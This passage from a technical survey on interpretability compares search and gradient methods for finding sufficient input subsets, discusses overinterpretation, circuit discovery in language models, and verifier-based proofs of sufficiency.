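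Greedy PIG and the region searches are less prone to this problem because they work on one input at a time with a fixed network, so no predictor can learn to extract information from which features they select. They can still leave out a unit like c if its baseline value equals its real value.

### Search and gradients with equal computation

In 2021, Hase and colleagues compared search methods with gradient methods on text, allowing each about 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. The search methods included random search, which draws random sets of the allowed size and keeps the best. They also included the researchers' own *parallel local search*, which starts from ten random sets, tries small changes to each, and accepts a change only if it improves the score.

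The table gives results, in percentage points, for networks trained on masked inputs. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in FEVER is to decide whether a passage supports a claim. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on randomly masked inputs, and gradient search finds a mask by gradient descent.

| Method | SNLI: sufficiency (lower is better) | SNLI: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | FEVER: sufficiency | FEVER: comprehensiveness |
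|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 32.9 | 43.2 | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| Gradient search | 34.0 | 49.4 | 2.6 | 11.4 |
| LIME | 27.1 | 75.3 | 0.4 | 22.1 |
| Random search | 15.4 | 84.6 | −1.2 | 18.8 |
| Parallel local search | 14.2 | 86.2 | −3.7 | 24.1 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. IG did poorly partly because, unlike the search methods, it doesn't optimise the measure in the table. This can't explain why gradient search lost to random search on both measures, since gradient search also looks for a set that preserves the prediction.

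Random search suits short texts. A text of 20 tokens has only 4,845 sets of four, so 1,000 draws cover about a fifth of them. For a photograph with 50,000 pixels, drawing more sets hardly helps, because almost all random tenths of the pixels look alike.

Newer gradient methods, such as Greedy PIG and SEAMS, have improved on IG, but their evaluations don't compare them with the best of many random sets. This omission probably matters little for pixels, but the comparison would be an easy control to add for image regions. Greedy search needs 240 tests to choose five of 50 regions, and the same number of tests could be used to score 240 random sets of five.

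## Whether the set is unique, and whether its sufficiency can be proved

One output can have several sufficient sets. In the dog example, the two eyes are redundant, so {1,3} and {2,3} each reproduce the full output of 8, and either eye alone gives 6. If a method returns {1,3}, that is a best pair, but someone who sees only that pair could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the other eye.

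### Removing backwards, then starting again

The sufficient input subsets (SIS) procedure, which Carter and colleagues published in 2018, can return more than one set. The user chooses a threshold that the output has to reach, and the procedure then works as follows:

1. Starting with all the units, remove the one whose removal leaves the output highest. Repeat until no units are left, and record the order.
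2. Put the units back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the output reaches the threshold. These units are the first sufficient set.
3. Remove that set for good and repeat steps 1 and 2 on the remaining units. Stop when the remaining units together no longer reach the threshold.

With a threshold of 6 in the dog example, step 1 removes one eye, then the collar, then the other eye. Putting the second eye back gives 6, so that eye forms the first set. The first eye and the collar still give 8 without the second eye, so a second pass finds the first eye. The collar alone gives only 2, so the procedure stops with two sets, one for each eye.

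Step 1 continues until no units are left because the output can fall below the threshold and recover later, for example when the procedure removes a distractor. Working backwards also handles units that are useful only together. In the street sign example, removing the lamp post lowers the output by 3 and removing half the sign lowers it by 10, so the procedure removes the lamp post first and the sign stays whole.

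The procedure guarantees that dropping any single unit from one of its sets takes the output below the threshold. It also guarantees that removing all the sets from the input together does too (unless they contain every unit). It doesn't guarantee finding every sufficient set. With a threshold of 8, it finds {2,3} and then stops, because the remaining eye gives only 6. It misses {1,3} because its sets can't share units, and both pairs include the collar. Carter and colleagues didn't allow sets to overlap because they wanted to keep the search feasible and the number of sets small.

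The first pass takes as many network runs as a full greedy ranking, which is about 525,000 for a 32 × 32 pixel photograph and 1.26 billion for a 224 × 224 one.

### Confident predictions on meaningless pixels

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced Batched Gradient SIS, a gradient version of SIS for larger photographs. In each round, it ranks all the remaining pixels by the gradient of the output with respect to the mask and removes a batch of them. With batches of 100, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels would take about 500 gradient computations. The sets still reach the threshold, but they may be larger than those the slower procedure finds.

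The researchers applied the original procedure to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough for a network to predict a class with 99% confidence. People could not make out an object in these scattered pixels. When the researchers kept the top 5% of pixels in every test photograph and replaced the rest with the dataset average, networks trained on whole photographs classified the altered photographs as accurately as the originals. Their average confidence rose by 0.01 to 0.04.

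Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*. It also affected a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes designed to fool a classifier. Averaging the outputs of several networks and hiding random inputs during training each reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it.

The result shows that these networks can be confident without a recognisable object, so high confidence is poor evidence that the object is there. We can infer less from it about what a network relied on in the full photograph. There are roughly 10^87 ways to choose 51 of 1,024 pixels, and the search selects a choice that suits one network. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of images reduced to pixels chosen using that network, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of them. Two other architectures reached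 29.2% and 27.5%, where guessing would give 10%. The sets therefore seem to depend heavily on how one network responds to an almost empty image.

Carter and colleagues argue that the selected pixels are also genuine statistical patterns in the data. They trained new networks on only these pixels, and the networks classified the selected pixels of test photographs with little loss of accuracy. However, an already trained network had chosen the pixels to support its own prediction, which is usually correct. The pixels' positions may therefore reveal the class, as can happen in retraining tests, and the new networks may have learned partly from the first network's choices.

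The positions of the selected pixels can also result from how the selection procedure is implemented. For one network, they clustered along the bottom edge of the photographs, and the researchers traced this to how the procedure broke ties.

### Agreement between runs and between networks

SEAMS learns a mask by gradient descent. To measure how much its masks vary from run to run, Trędowicz and colleagues ran it with five random seeds on each photograph and compared the masks by *intersection over union*, the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one.

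| Masks compared | Intersection over union |
|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, different seeds | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, different seeds | 0.60 |
| ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.13 |

Two masks of equal size share about 76% of their pixels at a score of 0.62 and about 22% at 0.13. Two random masks that each covered 2% of a photograph would score 0.01, so the two architectures agree more than chance would predict. Their masks still select mostly different pixels, yet do about equally well on insertion and deletion tests.

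SEAMS starts every run from the same uniform mask, and the seed changes only the random distortions SEAMS applies, so the agreement between seeds doesn't show that a network has only one small sufficient set. Starting from very different masks would be a better way to look for others.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Repeated searches inside a language model also find different circuits. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is D. They used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture of all four, and extracted three circuits per condition in each model, for a total of 75.

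In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. But a circuit extracted from one sample of prompts had almost the same accuracy on another sample from that condition.

Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between the circuits extracted for rarer and for common words mean that the model processes those words differently. They added the edges found in only one condition to the edges found in all five. The added edges helped in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

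The shared edges are like the collar in the dog example, which belongs to both best pairs. Many of the others are interchangeable, like the eyes. Makou and colleagues recommend extracting several circuits and keeping the edges that appear in most of them, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* instead tries to find every *minimal* set, meaning every sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped. It trains a model to propose sets and assumes that adding units never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so if a set passes the test, every larger set that contains it is also sufficient. Each proposal earns credit for the sets that it, and no other proposal, shows to be sufficient.

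With a threshold of 8 in the dog example, suppose the model proposes {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}. Each pair receives credit for itself, but the full set receives none because its sufficiency already follows from that of the pairs. Training therefore favours both pairs, including the one that SIS misses.

On logic formulas with about 18 minimal sets each, the method found an average of 12 per formula. Standard reinforcement learning with a penalty on size found about one, because it converged on the smallest set. In Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 476 attention heads and MLP blocks, the method found 14, 10 and 8 circuits for three exam subjects. The 14 circuits for the first subject used 189 different components, only seven of which were in all 14.

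These counts may exaggerate how many ways the model can do the task. To qualify, a circuit had to remove at least 80% of the KL divergence caused by replacing every component. On new questions, the circuits removed only 38% on average across ten subjects. Many apparently fitted the particular prompts used in the search.

### What a proof has to cover

The tests of sufficiency so far replace the other units with particular values, such as a grey baseline or a contrasting prompt. A set S of inputs is *provably sufficient* if, with S fixed at its original values, the prediction stays the same for all values of the other inputs within a stated range. In the simplest version, each of the other inputs can move by up to ε in either direction, and no combination of these movements may change the predicted class.

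Suppose a network computes the score 6x₁ − 20x₂(1 − x₂) and predicts "dog" if the score is at least 3. Both inputs are 1, so the score is 6. If x₂ is set to a baseline of 0, the score is still 6, so the first input looks sufficient. But at x₂ = 0.5 the score is only 1, so the first input is not provably sufficient if x₂ can take any value from 0 to 1, even though testing only x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 would suggest that it is.

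A program called a *verifier* can settle such questions for some networks by either proving that no input in the range changes the prediction or finding one that does. Many verifiers work on ReLU networks, which are linear and easy to analyse once every ReLU is fixed as on or off. They split the problem into cases, one ReLU at a time, and calculate bounds that let them discard many cases at once. At worst, each undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases.

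### Dropping inputs one at a time

The usual way to build a provably sufficient set is to start with every input fixed and try freeing them one at a time. After freeing an input, the program calls a verifier to check whether the prediction can change. If it can, the program fixes that input again. Otherwise, the input stays free while the program tests the rest.

Calling the verifier once per input gives a set that is minimal but not necessarily the smallest, and the result depends on the order of the tests. In the review that calls a film both "nice" and "very good", with a threshold of 0.7, trying to delete "nice" first leaves {"very", "good"}, while trying "very" first leaves {"nice"}. For a general network, the number of verifier calls needed to find the smallest possible set can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

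Even the simpler procedure is difficult for small image networks. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a version that frees the inputs of a traffic-sign convolutional network in groups and lets the free inputs take any possible value. If the verifier ran out of time, they treated sufficiency as unproven and tried fixing more inputs. The resulting set is still provably sufficient, but it may include inputs that could be dropped.

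They added a step that saves combinations of ReLU states the verifier has already ruled out and reuses them in later calls with more inputs fixed. Reuse was possible on 70 of the 1,000 signs, and on those it reduced the average set found within the time limit only from 849 features to 844. The sets may be this large because the verifier timed out, or because the prediction must stay the same whatever values the other pixels take.

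Elsaleh and colleagues reported running times for a related task, which was to find the largest change to the whole image that could not alter a digit classifier's prediction. The classifier had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. With reuse, they solved the task for 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit, averaging 234 seconds per image.

### Smallest sets for additive networks

The smallest set is much easier to find when inputs don't interact. A *neural additive model* passes each input through its own small network and adds up the results. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this structure to find the set in two steps. A verifier first bounds how far each input could lower the score, closely enough to rank the inputs. Binary search then finds how many inputs the method can free, starting with the least damaging.

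Suppose the score is 5, the prediction holds as long as the score is at least 0, and four inputs could lower it by 1, 2, 2 and 5. Freeing the first three lowers the score to 0 at worst, so the smallest sufficient set contains only the fourth. A program that frees the fourth input first would have to keep the other three.

The table compares this method with dropping inputs one at a time, either in order of the output's sensitivity to them or in the order they appear in the data. It gives the average number of inputs kept and the time per explanation.

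| Data | Smallest set | One at a time, by sensitivity | One at a time, as listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.3 (637 s) | 16.6 (635 s) |
| Credit | 3.8 (133 s) | 3.8 (408 s) | 12.4 (474 s) |
| Home loans | 5.6 (318 s) | 9.5 (250 s) | 15.6 (146 s) |

Additive models can't represent interactions between inputs, which often matter for accuracy. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that allowing interactions among even a small, fixed number of inputs makes finding the smallest set as hard, in the worst case, as it is for general networks. It also gives an efficient method for models in which the interacting inputs form small, separate groups. The method treats each group as a single part of the sum.

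On all nine tabular datasets with interactions between pairs of inputs, this method found smaller sets than dropping inputs one at a time, and it was faster on seven. For home loans, it kept 21% of the inputs on average and took 710 seconds, while dropping inputs one at a time, in two different orders, kept 55% and 62% and took about 3,000 seconds. Models with interactions among four inputs were already much harder.

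The paper also gives a stricter definition of sufficiency for models whose groups overlap, in which a shared input can take a different value in each part of the sum. In the paper's example, two parts share one input, and their total is 1 whether that input is 0 or 1. If the input is 0 in one part and 1 in the other, the total can fall to −4, so the stricter test rejects a set that is sufficient in the ordinary sense. Any set that passes is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may be larger than necessary.

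### Proofs compared with sets found by gradients

A set from Greedy PIG or a learned mask is usually tested by measuring the network's output under one kind of replacement for the omitted inputs. An experiment by Bassan and colleagues suggests that even extensive testing can fall far short of proof. They repeated their search on additive models but replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The search took five to seven seconds instead of minutes and returned smaller sets, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of them as sufficient on the credit data and 25% on the home loan data. Searching for the smallest set may make such errors more likely, because the search lets more inputs vary until the prediction is close to changing.

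Proofs depend on the chosen range, much as tests depend on the baseline. The experiments on nine datasets allowed changes of at most 0.1. On the breast cancer data, which have 30 inputs, the smallest sets contained 1.6% of the inputs on average, or about half an input, so more than half of the sets must have been empty. An empty set means that no allowed change to the inputs can alter the prediction, but it doesn't identify the evidence behind the prediction. A grey or zero baseline can lie far outside this range, so a set can be provably sufficient and still fail the baseline test.

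A set can be provably sufficient without being unique. If the dog network's output only has to reach 6, each eye alone is provably sufficient, whatever the mask values of the other units, because adding units in that example never lowers the output.

Gradients and proofs can also be combined. A verifier can check a finished set chosen by gradients in one call, while building a set from scratch usually takes a call for every input. A gradient ranking could also supply the order in which to drop inputs. Results for additive models suggest that a good order sometimes makes the set much smaller. Ordering by sensitivity reduced the average set on the credit data from 12.4 inputs to 3.8, almost exactly the smallest possible, but made little difference on the breast cancer data.
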